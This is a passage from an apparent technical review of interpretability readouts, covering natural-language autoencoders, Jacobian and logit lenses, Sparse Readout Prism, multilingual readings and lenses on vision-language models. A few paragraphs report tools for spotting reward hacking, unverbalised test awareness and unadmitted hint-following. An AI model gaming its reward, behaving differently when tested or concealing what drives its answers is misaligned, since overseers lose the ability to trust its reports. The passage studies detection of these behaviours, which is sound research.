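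*Natural-language autoencoders* (NLAs) try to keep such descriptions honest by checking them. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains, they use two adapted copies of the model. A verbaliser V turns a state into text, and a reconstructor R turns the text back into a state. Training rewards a small error,

$$\lVert h - R(V(h))\rVert^2,$$

so the text must contain enough information to recover the state.

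That still allows false statements. Suppose the topic of a conversation contributes a vector of length 10 to the state, and the speaker's mood contributes a vector of length 1. If the vector for each wrong value is at right angles to the correct one, a wrong topic adds 200 to the squared error and a wrong mood adds 2. A description with the right topic and an invented mood would therefore score almost as well as a fully correct one.

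*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared the true description of a state with alternatives. The true description won all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other states. It won only 56 to 64% of the time, little better than chance, against versions of itself with one, two or four claims falsified in fluent prose. A description can thus identify its state almost perfectly while a reader has no good way to tell which of its claims are true.

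More training doesn't solve this by itself. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that it makes descriptions more useful for predicting what a model will do but also adds unsupported details. Chen's alternative, Flow-NLA, trains on the whole range of states that fit a description instead of a single best guess, and it slowed the growth of unsupported details in three model families. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) introduced extensions that reduce false claims and others that let NLAs use information from several layers and positions. It also found that long training can lower performance on some auditing tasks.

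### Direct comparisons

Gurnee and colleagues compared three readouts by giving them to an automated investigator, a copy of Claude Opus 4.6. The investigator received six transcripts and had to judge 18 claims about what the model had been thinking. It could query a readout at any position. Another model scored its answers and evidence out of ten. With the J-lens, limited to 25 tokens from one layer, the investigator did about as well as with an NLA in four of the six cases, and modestly better overall than with an SAE.

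The J-lens investigator did much worse than the NLA investigator in the other two cases. On a case of reward hacking, where a model games the measure that decides its reward, it scored 4.5 and the NLA investigator scored 10.0. The lens had returned "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", which were too vague to establish what the model thought it was doing. In the other case, the model answered an English message in Russian, and the scores were 6.0 and 9.9. According to the answer key, the model assumed from the start that the user was Russian, before the message mentioned vodka. The lens returned no Russian-related tokens that early, so the J-lens investigator rejected the claim.

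But the answer key came from earlier work with NLAs, so an NLA investigator was almost certain to agree with it, while a J-lens investigator lost points for every disagreement, even if the NLA was wrong. The Russian case is still unresolved because NLA descriptions separate true claims from false ones poorly. A probe for the user's nationality, trained on other conversations, could help settle it.

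Gurnee and colleagues also used NLA verdicts to check whether the lens can detect that a model recognises a test. In Opus 4.6, they compared the scores of two words, "fictional" and "simulation", with those of unrelated words. The results agreed fairly well with an NLA's verdicts (AUROC 0.853). A model with a known hidden behaviour gives a firmer standard than those verdicts. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses such a model and measures how well the probability that the lens gives to a list of words predicts the behaviour. It tries several lists, including one from Gurnee and colleagues. A weak result in such a test could be due to the choice of words rather than the lens.

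A user of the J-lens that Neuronpedia released for Qwen2.5-7B tested it on a model that sometimes follows hints without admitting it. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting this on new examples. A simple classifier that counts words in the transcript, weighting rare words more heavily, scored 0.690, and the difference was smaller than the user's preset threshold for a meaningful improvement. As a control, the user removed the hints from the prompts but kept the labels, so there was no hint-following to detect. The lens still scored 0.591 (interval 0.532 to 0.659). The user treats that as chance, but it may mean that some questions make hint-following more likely and that the lens's score partly reflects the question. When the user deleted the model's written reasoning, the lens kept some of its signal, scoring 0.620, while verbalisers trained on the same model gave one constant output.

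## How the tokeniser and the fitting text shape the words that appear

Lenses built from different texts can return different words for the same state. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B a Chinese prompt that asks for the capital of the UK, and read the model's state at layer 26 with two Jacobian lenses. The lens built from English texts returned "London", and the one built from Chinese texts returned 伦敦, the Chinese name for the city. Both lenses read the same state, so the difference in language came from the lenses.

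### One state, two fitting texts

To measure how often this happens, He and colleagues built each lens from 100 web texts in one language and applied the lenses to the last position of the same 80 prompts. For Ministral-3-8B, an open model from the French company Mistral, they built a second lens for each language from 100 other texts to see how much readings vary by chance. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which two lenses ranked different tokens first, at four layers in roughly the last third of each model.

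| Lenses compared | First layer tested | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral, English and Chinese | 100 | 85 | 66 | 64 |
| Ministral, two English | 8 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Ministral, two Chinese | 10 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Qwen, English and Chinese | 80 | 66 | 51 | 62 |
| Qwen, English and German | 80 | 78 | 50 | 29 |
| Qwen, English and Chinese, ridge regression | 91 | 94 | 78 | 24 |
| Qwen, Jacobian and ridge regression, both English | 92 | 62 | 49 | 49 |

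On Ministral, the language of the fitting text matters far more than which texts are used within a language. Qwen has no same-language comparison, but using 300 texts per lens instead of 100 changed the Jacobian lenses' disagreement by at most seven percentage points. The last two rows use a linear regression related to the tuned lens. Replacing the Jacobian lens with this regression, while keeping the English texts, changed the top token about as often as changing the language did.

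The Jacobian lens probably favours English words because it averages a state's effects over its fitting texts, and in English texts the model mostly writes English. Suppose strengthening a direction that represents the city of London raises "London" by 3 logits and 伦敦 by 0.2 in English texts, and the reverse in Chinese texts. A lens built from texts that are 90% English gives "London" an average effect of 2.72 and 伦敦 only 0.48, so it will favour "London" even when applied to a Chinese prompt.

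Two lenses might give different top tokens on every prompt even though the tokens mean the same thing. Checking whether the tokens match can't detect this, because it counts "London" and 伦敦 (Chinese for "London") as a mismatch, just as it would two unrelated words.

### Splitting the row for "bug"

The opposite problem arises when one token has several meanings. "Bug" has a single row in $W_U$, whether it means an insect or a software fault. For example, if this row is (2, 2), with insects on the first axis and software on the second, a state of (4, 0.5) from a nature text gives the token a score of 8 + 1 = 9, and a state of (0.5, 4) from a programming text gives it 1 + 8 = 9. The scores are equal, but the larger term in each sum shows which meaning applies.

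The method that He and colleagues propose, Sparse Readout Prism (SRP), looks for such parts by training a sparse autoencoder on the rows of $W_U$ instead of on states. It writes each token's row as

$$w_v = \mu + \sum_i z_{v,i}\,d_i + r_v,$$

where μ is the average row, the $d_i$ are feature directions shared by all tokens, $z_{v,i}$ is the amount of feature i in the row, and $r_v$ is the error. In Qwen3.5-2B, each row uses at most 256 features from a dictionary of 65,536. If $\tilde h$ is the state after the lens has corrected and normalised it, the token's score splits in the same way:

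$$w_v\cdot\tilde h = \mu\cdot\tilde h + \sum_i z_{v,i}\,(d_i\cdot\tilde h) + r_v\cdot\tilde h$$

The lens and its scores stay exactly as they were. In the difference between two tokens' scores, the term with μ cancels.

After "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the logit lens scores "bug" 20.37 logits above "insect" in Qwen3.5-2B. The features contribute 20.43 logits to this difference and the error term contributes −0.06. The features that favour "bug" concern defects, crashes and debugging. After "The child watched a tiny crawling", features for mosquitoes and bees favour "bug" over "error".

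He and colleagues tested this on sentences labelled with the intended sense of an ambiguous word. For each sense, they picked the eight features that best distinguished it in training examples, then assigned each new sentence to the sense whose features contributed most. Accuracy averaged over senses was 89.9% and 92.3% on two Qwen models and 79.8% on a Llama model, compared with about 41% when they shuffled the training labels. A simple classifier that used the whole state did better, at 92.0 to 97.1%. The features therefore recover most of what the state contains about the sense, and they show which related tokens the sense involves.

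The decomposition is less reliable when two tokens' scores are close. Across 8,009 score differences from six models, the features gave the right sign and came within half of the true size in 72 to 81% of cases, depending on the model. The best of six simpler methods did 8.9 to 17.3 percentage points worse. But where the scores were closest, SRP met this standard only 23% of the time.

He and colleagues used the features to check whether lenses that return different words do so for the same reason, comparing the feature that contributed most to each lens's top token. For "London" and 伦敦, it was the same feature. At their best layers, the English and Chinese lenses had the same dominant feature on 75% of prompts on Qwen and 78% on Ministral, and the English and German lenses on 81%.

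Those percentages include prompts on which both lenses returned the same token. Where the English and Chinese lenses returned different tokens, the dominant feature matched in 44% of cases on Qwen and about 60% on Ministral. At the earliest layer tested, it matched on only 26% of all prompts on Qwen and about 45% on Ministral. The average cosine between the full sets of contributions was about 0.70 across languages, compared with 0.98 to 0.99 for lenses fitted on the same language and less than 0.10 for different concepts. So the content is often related across fitting languages, but the fitting text also changes how much each feature contributes.

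### Do multilingual models think in English?

Wendler and colleagues (*Do Llamas Work in English?*, 2024) read English words from the middle layers of models that were processing other languages. Zhao and colleagues (2024) proposed that models convert other languages into English internally before answering. Much of the debate since then, including work by Schut and colleagues (2025), has relied mainly on lens readings.

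The language of the words that appear seems to depend on what a model was trained on. In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) applied the logit lens to three models as they translated single words. In Llama 3.1-8B, which was trained mainly on English, English words dominated until the final layers when the model translated from English to Chinese. In a Llama 2 model adapted to Chinese, Chinese words dominated most layers during the same task. Aya-23-8B, trained on a balanced mix of languages, favoured English but also gave noticeable probability to other languages, including Japanese, in layers 20 to 27.

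The logit lens uses no fitting text, so fitting can't explain these differences. The English words are ambiguous, though, because the input word in this task is also in English. Across all 54 tasks, in 13 languages, the output language significantly affected the readings for 12 of the languages, and the input language did so for 7.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* adds a causal test. Asked in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 大 ("big"), while the J-lens shows the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped these for "long" and "longer", the answer became 长 ("long"). They suggest that the model in some sense "thinks in English".

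The swap shows that the model uses this direction to reach a Chinese answer, but it doesn't show that the direction is English. A model might use one direction for largeness in every language. A lens built mostly from English texts would label it "big", one built from Chinese texts might label it 大, and a swap could work with either lens. On 39 of the 80 prompts that He and colleagues gave Qwen, the most common script across layers was Latin with the English lens and Chinese with the Chinese lens. This split was rarer with 300 fitting texts, but it still makes the language of a top token poor evidence about the language of the computation. Gurnee and colleagues describe tests that varied the number of fitting texts and which positions counted, but these tests did not compare languages.

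Fitting text can't be the whole explanation either. On the same prompt about opposites, the logit lens, which involves no fitting, also returned "big" or "large" before the Chinese answer. The high scores of these English words could partly reflect the output vectors of English tokens, though.

Further evidence comes from the weights. Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens to read a transcoder, a sparse network trained to imitate a feed-forward layer. For one feature, the input direction returned "water" in several languages along with common French words, and the output direction returned "eau", French for water. The feature seems to combine a concept shared between languages with separate information about which language to use.

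That account fits the evidence better than a literal translation into English, and the overlap in SRP features also supports it. English could still have a special role if the shared directions lie closest to English tokens. One could test this by repeating the swap on the same Chinese prompts with vectors from an English lens and from a Chinese lens, at equal strength. If the English vectors changed the answers more reliably, the "English" label would reflect more than the fitting text.

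The result on fitting text does little to weaken the findings from swapping spiders and ants, or 21 and 42, because those experiments depend on which concept the model uses, regardless of the language of its label.

### What the tokeniser can name

Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, such as 结构简单 ("simple in structure") and 也是中国 ("is also China"). He et al. applied the logit lens to Qwen3.5-2B as it read "It was the best of times, it". At the last word, the top token was 也是中国 at layer 17, 最差 ("worst") at layer 18 and "was" from layer 19. "Worst" fits the text because Dickens's sentence continues "was the worst of times", but "is also China" does not. On Ministral, the lens returned the English word "worst" for the same text. The Chinese tokens therefore don't show that Qwen processes the English sentence in Chinese.

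Such long tokens can also reveal things that a mostly English vocabulary has no entry for. In their replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, Nanda, Blank and Bhatia noticed four Chinese tokens with meanings such as "what does this mean" and "this sentence". The J-lens returned them after ambiguous lines such as "the drummer boy marched in line," followed by a line break. "Song" or "poem" appeared shortly afterwards. The Chinese tokens were much less prominent when extra text made the genre clear. Steering against them made the model worse at working out the context, although the researchers call these results preliminary. Nanda suspects other models represent the same thing but have no single token for it.

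The tokeniser splits some concepts into fragments. When the unspoken step in a question was photosynthesis, the closest token the J-lens produced was "phot". The fragments also limit what researchers can change. When Gurnee and colleagues asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, replacing the vector for the whole name Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the answer from Russian to German. Replacing the J-lens vector for the first token of Tchaikovsky, "tch", with the one for "beeth" did not change the answer in this way.

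SRP sometimes makes a fragment intelligible. In one prompt about a "simple network architecture", the logit lens on Ministral returned "einf", the start of the German word *einfach* ("simple"), and later "straightforward" at the same position. Features for simplicity contributed to both tokens.

### Frequent tokens and long rows

A token's score also depends on the length of its row. If two rows point the same way and one is twice as long, its score is twice as large, so its token ranks higher whenever the scores are positive. Nanda raises this as a possible problem for the claim about English. If the rows for English words are somewhat longer, perhaps because the words are more common, English will be overrepresented among the top tokens.

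Frequency also has a measurable effect on which words appear. In *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) took the final states of Qwen, Llama and Mistral models and made text embeddings, which are vectors that summarise a passage for uses such as search. When they scored these embeddings against $W_U$, the top tokens were mostly common words that carried little information about the passage.

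To trace these words, they constructed the state that best reproduces the overall frequency of each token,

$$\hat h = W_U^{+}\log \hat p,$$

where $\hat p$ holds the token frequencies in a large collection of text and $W_U^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of the output matrix. They then removed one singular direction of $W_U$ at a time. The scores of the 100 most frequent tokens changed most when they removed directions from either end of the ranking, those that $W_U$ amplifies most and those it amplifies least. Their correction, EmbedFilter, keeps only the directions in between, and it improved results on a standard embedding benchmark by up to 14.1%.

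Copying this filter into a lens would be risky. Xu found that the weakest directions carry much of the difference between a model's two leading candidates, so removing them could suppress common words but also erase the distinctions a reader cares about. In addition, Wu and colleagues designed the filter for comparing passages, not for reading a state in the middle layers.

The simpler corrections have limits too. Subtracting the average row leaves the ranking unchanged. Cosines remove the effect of row length but depend on the choice of coordinates. A researcher can subtract each token's average score over many texts, so that a word ranks high only when it scores above its own usual level, but this average again depends on the texts. For their template lens, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the few words that kept appearing regardless of the subject, which they found effective but not principled.

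### Features of the output matrix as the unit

Unlike tokens, SRP features separate the senses of one word and connect words that share a meaning. They also show what makes up a word's score. He and colleagues examined Ministral's rows for 19 city names and found a feature for major cities among the three largest in 16 rows, and a feature for the correct country among the four largest in 17. In the sentence about the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, features for France and for major cities already supported "Paris" when it first became the top token. A feature for the spelling "par" became prominent only later.

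However, features are harder to read than a list of words, because a median of 65 to 107 features, depending on the model, are needed to account for 80% of the contributions to a score, and someone has to name them. When one of the researchers checked 99 feature labels from their figures, 14 described only the form of a token, such as a capital letter or a leading space.

The features also vary between training runs. He and colleagues trained the same kind of dictionary on Qwen3.5-2B from three random starting points. At the larger dictionary size, the closest matching directions in two runs had an average cosine of only 0.31 to 0.34. The groups of tokens were more stable. Typically, up to three features from one run combined recovered 83 to 90% of the top tokens of a feature from another. The runs therefore produce much the same families of words but divide them differently among features,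 whereas the list of tokens is the same every time.

The features also miss what the vocabulary can't express, because they come from the rows of $W_U$. If the model keeps a count of characters but never turns it into number words, the count won't show up as a feature of those words. The causal evidence is still limited. He and colleagues removed feature directions from the corrected state just before scoring it, and the scores fell roughly as predicted. This tests whether the features explain the lens's scores, but not whether the model computes with them.

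Researchers could use the J-lens to test whether features are a better unit than tokens for describing what the model computes. A token's J-lens vector at layer l is $J_l^\top w_v$, so a feature's is $J_l^\top d_i$, and the two kinds of vector can be swapped in the same way. Researchers could exchange a feature for largeness with one for length and ask for opposites in English, Chinese and German. If this changed the answers more reliably than swapping any one language's tokens, features would be the better unit.

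## Reading image patches through a language model's vocabulary

A vision-language model (VLM) processes images and text with the same layers, but the positions that hold image patches never held a vocabulary token. Researchers can still score these positions against the vocabulary, and the name of the pictured object sometimes scores highest. What that word describes depends on how the image enters the language model.

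### From patches to states

Most VLMs join two separately trained networks, a vision encoder and a language model. A small network called the *connector* maps each of the encoder's vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$, roughly one per patch, to the width of the language model's states, and the results stand in front of the embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_m$ of the text:

$$p_i = \mathrm{proj}(v_i), \qquad x = [\,p_1, \dots, p_n,\; e_1, \dots, e_m\,]$$

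Audio-language models take in sound in much the same way. The connector can be as simple as a single matrix. Krojer and colleagues built nine VLMs from three language models and three vision encoders, froze both networks, and trained only the connector to predict captions. The loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \text{image}),$$

where the sum covers only the caption's tokens. Nothing in it rewards an image position for naming what it holds. As Esmaeilkhani and Latecki point out in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026), image positions receive only an indirect training signal, through the text positions that attend to them. The final state at an image position doesn't even affect the output, because no later layer reads it and the model doesn't generate text from it. So the best argument for the vocabulary in a text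 model, that the model computes exactly these scores at its last layer, doesn't apply to patches.

$W_U$ produces scores for any vector of the right width, but an image patch's scores may be meaningful because each layer applies the same weights to patches and words. Geva and colleagues found that many feed-forward neurons raise the scores of groups of related words. If a patch of fur activates neurons that the word "cat" also activates, those neurons raise the scores of the same words by adding the same directions to the patch's state.

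### Objects stay at their own patches

*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) first tested whether an object's own patches hold the information about it, or whether the model relies instead on a few background patches with unusually long vectors. Other researchers had found that such background patches carry information about the whole picture.

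They mainly used LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM with 576 positions per image. They collected 4,318 photographs in which the model recognised a small object until noise covered it. Then they replaced some of the image vectors with an average vector and counted how many correct answers became wrong. For open questions such as "What is on the bed?", they used a separate set of 100 images.

| Vectors replaced | Average number | Describing the picture | Yes/no question | Open question |
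|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object's patches and their neighbours | 33 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Patches that most affect the answer, by a gradient method | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random patches | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Background patches with long vectors | 3 | 5% | 0% | 3% |

The information is therefore mostly local, so it makes sense to read one patch at a time. Neo and colleagues applied the logit lens to 170 photographs with larger objects. In the best layer for each photograph, typically about three quarters of the way through the model, the top token matched the object's name at an average of 23.7% of the object's patches. The average was 6.5% in Qwen2-VL-2B, a smaller Alibaba model.

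Choosing the best layer for each image inflates these figures, but accepting only the object's name lowers them by excluding other accurate descriptions. For a patterned sweater, the lens returned "diam", presumably the start of "diamond", and "cross", which describe the pattern better than "sweater" would.

Other readings seem to have no effect. On a picture of apples, the lens showed number words at background patches, as if the model had counted the fruit there. Replacing those patches' vectors changed neither the model's description nor the number words in the lens.

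Neo and colleagues also blocked attention from the last text position to the object's patches and their neighbours. Accuracy fell to 82% of its normal level when they did this in the middle-to-late layers, and to 67% when they did it in all layers. So the model takes information from these patches at roughly the depth where object names become readable, though it may use something other than the name's vocabulary direction.

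### Comparing patches with words in context

Even when the logit lens correctly names an object, many of its readings at nearby patches are punctuation, word fragments or unrelated Chinese tokens. Krojer and colleagues suspected that the problem was comparing patches with the rows of $W_U$. Each row represents a word the model is about to write, while a patch is more like a word the model has already read. Their method, LatentLens, instead compares patches with the model's hidden states for words in sentences.

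LatentLens stores the states of words from about three million short image descriptions at eight layers, keeping up to 20 contexts per token. To read a patch, it finds the stored states from any of these layers that have the highest cosine similarity to the patch's own state, and returns their words and sentences. For a patch on a church tower, one result was "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks". In a sample of 50 successful readings, the sentence described the patch better than the word alone in 64% of cases and was misleading in 8%.

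The researchers used GPT-5 to judge the readings, giving it the top five words and the picture with a box around the patch and its eight neighbours. A patch counted as interpretable if at least one word named something visible in the box, a related idea, or something elsewhere in the picture. They also labelled 1,020 cases themselves and agreed with GPT-5 on 84.4% of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.68.

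Averaged over the layers of 15 VLMs, the nine they built and six existing ones, the results were:

| Word list | Patches judged interpretable |
|---|---|
| Words in context (LatentLens) | 68% |
| Input embeddings | 32% |
| Output matrix (logit lens) | 24% |

LatentLens did well at nearly every layer of the nine purpose-built models. Results for the existing models varied more, from 86% for Molmo-7B-D down to 33–35% for two models with over 30 billion parameters. Size alone doesn't explain the variation, since Molmo-72B reached 78%.

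The judge's rules are lenient, so these percentages need a baseline. About 12% of one model's patches already passed after 100 training steps, when its connector had learned very little. LatentLens also has better candidates than the logit lens because its words come from descriptions of pictures, while the logit lens uses the full vocabulary, which includes computer code, punctuation and dozens of languages. LatentLens can also join fragments into whole words, such as "b", "elf" and "ry" into "belfry". Limiting the logit lens to tokens from the same descriptions would show how much of the 44-point gap comes from comparing words in context.

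Some logit lens readings don't describe the patch because they are predictions of the next token. At a patch showing the printed word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch" and the logit lens returned "potato". A tuned lens doesn't solve this problem. Krojer and colleagues tested four models, and on the one where the logit lens worked best, using a tuned lens instead lowered the interpretable share from 34% to 25%. This is unsurprising because a tuned lens learns to match the model's final prediction at each position, and the model was never trained to make predictions at image positions.

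### Why early patches resemble middle-layer text

An image patch that has just entered the language model is most similar to text representations from the middle layers, often layer 8 or 16 of about 30. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap and found it in all six of the existing vision-language models they tested, as well as their own.

A token's input vector is the same in every sentence, and the language model needs several layers to compute the word's meaning in context. The vision encoder has already done similar processing on the patch. In the nine models with frozen networks, the cosine between a text state and its own input vector often fell below 0.4 by layer 4, while for patches it often stayed above 0.8 into the middle layers. The encoder's processing also explains why input embeddings make poor labels for patches even at the first layer.

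Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*. They joined a frozen CLIP encoder to a frozen Gemma 2 model with a single trained matrix, and read the patches with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on Gemma's text states. The descriptions of the most active features began to match the picture well only around layer 18 of 26, and the SAEs reconstructed the patches poorly until then.

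The two results are compatible because an SAE for layer 2 has learned only what text looks like at layer 2, while LatentLens can match the same patch to text from layer 8. Krojer and colleagues also found that patch vectors are often 10 to 100 times as long as text vectors. This difference in length doesn't affect cosine similarity, but it can badly disrupt an SAE. So a patch vector in an early layer can point in a meaningful direction even if the early layers, which developed for text, are poorly suited to using it.

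At image positions, another list of words gives a better readout than the fixed vocabulary. The language model still supplies all the vectors for this list, but the researcher chooses what goes into it. Descriptions of everyday scenes would probably work badly for X-rays. Unlike a row of $W_U$, a LatentLens vector has no known link to the output, and Krojer and colleagues didn't test whether the words LatentLens returns affect what the model does.

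### Reading the vision encoder itself

None of these lenses can reach inside the vision encoder, whose states usually have a different width and belong to another network. In November 2026, Huang and Wang got around this in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* by extending the Jacobian lens. Their method, MC-Lens, measures how a small change to an encoder state affects the language model's final states at text positions. It averages this effect over patches and examples:

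$$J_l^{\mathrm{enc}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{examples}}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n}\;\sum_{q\,\in\,\text{text}} \frac{\partial h_q^{L}}{\partial h_p^{\mathrm{enc},\,l}}\right]$$

The resulting matrix converts an encoder state to the input width of $W_U$. The sum excludes effects on image positions, because the model generates no text there and those effects would otherwise dominate.

At first the lens returned words such as "photo" and "image" for almost every picture. States from different pictures share a large common part, and it dominates the scores. Suppose any photograph adds 10 to the score of "photo", and a bicycle adds 1 to the score of "bicycle". The ranking will then hardly ever mention the bicycle. Huang and Wang therefore subtract the average state $\mu_l$ of a set of ordinary photographs:

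$$\text{scores} = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\big(J_l\,(h-\mu_l)\big)$$

They tested this on 128 pictures of single objects, using the average state over all image positions at a late layer of the language model in Qwen3-VL-8B. The object's name was among the top ten tokens for 0.8% of the pictures without the subtraction and for 69.5% with it. But when they scored every position separately and kept each token's best score, subtraction lowered the figure from 6.3% to 1.6%. The correction is therefore well supported for a whole picture but not for single patches. With subtraction, the reading also describes how a picture differs from the average photograph, so it omits anything that most photographs share.

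Object names become easier to read towards the end of the encoder, harder at the start of the language model, and then easier again. The drop probably occurs because the lens is less accurate in the language model's early layers, as it is for text. Image positions can't have lost information about the picture and then regained it, because they have no other source for it.

Huang and Wang also made maps that label individual patches with words. In a kitchen scene, "banana", "apple" and "cup" appeared on the right objects. On a desk, the lens labelled a plant pot "cup" at encoder layer 18 and "plant" at layer 25. These maps are easier to get right than a reading without a fixed word list, because the researchers supplied a short list and accepted its highest-ranked word if that word was in the top 10,000.

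At the last position before the answer, the readings depend on the question. For a picture of a blue cup and a yellow book, a question about the object on the left raised "cup" above "book" in the middle and later layers. It also made "blue" easier to read, although the question didn't ask about colour. The readings at the image patches can't depend on the question, because the patches come before it and the model attends only to earlier positions.

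### Changing the country behind a flag

Huang and Wang tested whether the model uses these directions by showing it a Canadian flag and swapping the "Canada" and "Australia" J-lens directions in its language model. The model then answered "Australia" when asked for the country, but still answered "Ottawa" when asked for the capital.

A larger set of directions changed the capital too. For each country, they chose the J-lens vectors that together best rebuilt what was distinctive about the state. For Canada these included "maple", which ranked only 116th in the ordinary readout. If $P$ projects onto the chosen directions for both countries, the edited state is

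$$h_{\text{new}} = (I-P)\,h_{\text{Canada}} + P\,h_{\text{Australia}},$$

where $h_{\text{Australia}}$ comes from a run with the Australian flag. With 25 directions per country, the model answered "Canberra". Over many pairs of flags, five directions per country were enough to change nearly every capital, whereas about eight directions for spellings and translations of the country's name changed fewer than half. A country that enters as a picture thus seems to be spread over many associated words.

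The model also computes "Canberra" in the run with the Australian flag, and the edit copies part of that run's state at every layer. Huang and Wang excluded the answer's own tokens when choosing directions, but the edit could still copy some of the answer through related directions.

Another experiment tested how much the model depends on the chosen directions. With 35 directions per country, copying the part of the state along those directions into a run with a plain grey picture restored the right capital about 85% of the time. Removing that part from the normal run also spoiled the answer in only 15% of cases. The word directions can carry the country's identity, but the model usually has other ways to produce the capital.

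All these edits were to the language model. Editing a patch inside the encoder along its "cat" and "dog" directions would test more directly whether the encoder's own states are organised this way.

### Visual facts that don't reach the top of the list

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki found that maps of where the logit lens detects an object are weak in Qwen2.5-VL. They attribute this to the language model's attention layers moving information from image positions to text positions. But attention copies information without erasing it at the source, so a simpler explanation is that nothing in training keeps patch representations close to word directions. Their remedy, which works under either explanation, is a training term that raises the probability of "cat" at patches showing a cat and lowers it elsewhere. This almost guarantees sharper maps. They also report fewer hallucinations and better pointing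 at objects, which is more interesting because the term doesn't directly reward either.

Without such training, a word far down the list can still be informative. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, compare the right word's rank only with those of its rivals. Suppose a traffic light is red, and at one of its patches "red" ranks 9,000th, "green" 12,000th, "blue" 15,000th and "yellow" 4,000th. None would appear in a top-ten list, but "red" ranks above two of its three rivals, so it scores 2/3. A small classifier combines these scores across layers to predict whether the patches support the right answer. Because the patches come before the question, any support must come from the picture.

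They applied this to questions about colour, material and shape in about 6,000 photographs. When LLaVA-1.6 answered wrongly, its patches supported the right answer in 84.4% of cases. For Qwen2.5-VL the figure was 70.0%. To allow for mistakes by the classifier, Veikherman and colleagues derived a lower bound on the true share μ of errors in which the evidence was present:

$$\mu \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{P(\text{no evidence found})}{P(\text{no evidence found after adding noise to the object})}$$

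This gives at least 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. The bound assumes that the classifier finds no evidence at least as often when the evidence is missing as when noise partly hides the object. This assumption could fail if the classifier relies on typical associations. For example, a table's outline might suggest "wood" even when the encoder has missed the material, and noise would hide the outline as well.

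A further test gives the diagnosis some support. Making the text positions attend more to the object's patches corrected 25.2% of the errors where the classifier had found evidence and 12% of the other errors. The corrections in the second group suggest that the classifier also misses some evidence.

The exact scores of a few dozen tokens can contain more information than the words themselves. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed three VLMs pictures of coloured blocks and asked questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" They trained probes to recover other facts from each model's state just before its one-word answer, or from scores computed from that state. The table gives the accuracy for Qwen3-VL in per cent.

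| Fact about the picture | Chance | State at best layer | Tuned-lens scores of 2 tokens at all layers | Final scores of 2 tokens | Final scores of 30–40 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the object in question | 12 | 83 | 65 | 16 | 84 |
| Its material | 50 | 83 | 73 | 52 | 62 |
| Its size | 50 | 89 | 84 | 59 | 76 |
| Its place in a 3 × 3 grid | 11 | 32 | 20 | 11 | 15 |
| Colours of the other objects | 50 | 69 | 64 | 50 | 64 |

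The colour result is partly trivial because many of the questions mention the colour. But the probes also recovered properties that the questions left out. When the probes used far more tokens, their accuracy fell to chance for most of these properties. The larger set of tokens contains the smaller one, so Fedzechkina and colleagues suspect that the probes overfit.

The researchers had also blurred many of the pictures or added noise to them. This affects Qwen3-VL's answer, and a trained probe can roughly estimate how strong the damage was from the model's two final scores, essentially "yes" and "no". Those two scores contain little information about the objects. A probe given a few dozen scores can recover a good deal about material and size, though a person reading the tokens in order would learn little about either. The scores therefore contain more information about the picture than the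 list of words does, but neither contains much about location.

### Vision, or the language model's use of it

In Krojer and colleagues' experiments, patches from DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without any text, were about as readable as patches from encoders trained with captions. The words read from DINOv2's patches must therefore come from the language model and from the captions used to train the connector.

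They also kept one vision encoder and language model fixed and changed only the connector's training task, from writing captions to identifying whether an object was at the top or bottom of the picture. The share of interpretable patches fell from 72% to 38%, and none of the top five matches were the same as before. The patches that still passed mostly matched generic words such as "upper", "background" and "outside", which is another sign that the judge is lenient.

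The frozen encoder produced the same vectors in both models, so the words can't have changed because it detected something different. Words read from a language model's vocabulary mainly reflect what the connector passes on in a form the language model can use. If "cat" appears at a patch, the encoder very probably detected something cat-like there. But if the patch shows a cat and the word doesn't appear, the encoder may have missed the cat, the connector may have dropped the information, or the language model may represent the cat in some other way.

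A classifier trained directly on the encoder's states can help tell these cases apart. Fu and colleagues (2025), cited by Veikherman and colleagues, found that information easily recovered from the encoder may not affect a VLM's answer.

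## Class labels as the vocabulary of an image classifier

An image classifier built as a transformer ends in nearly the same way as a language model. A vision transformer (ViT) keeps a residual stream at each patch of a picture, as a language model does at each token. It usually has one extra position, the *summary token*, which starts from the same vector for every picture and gathers information from the patches through attention. After the last layer, the model multiplies the summary token's state by a matrix E with one row per class:

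$$z = E\,h_{\mathrm{sum}}, \qquad E \in \mathbb{R}^{C \times d}$$

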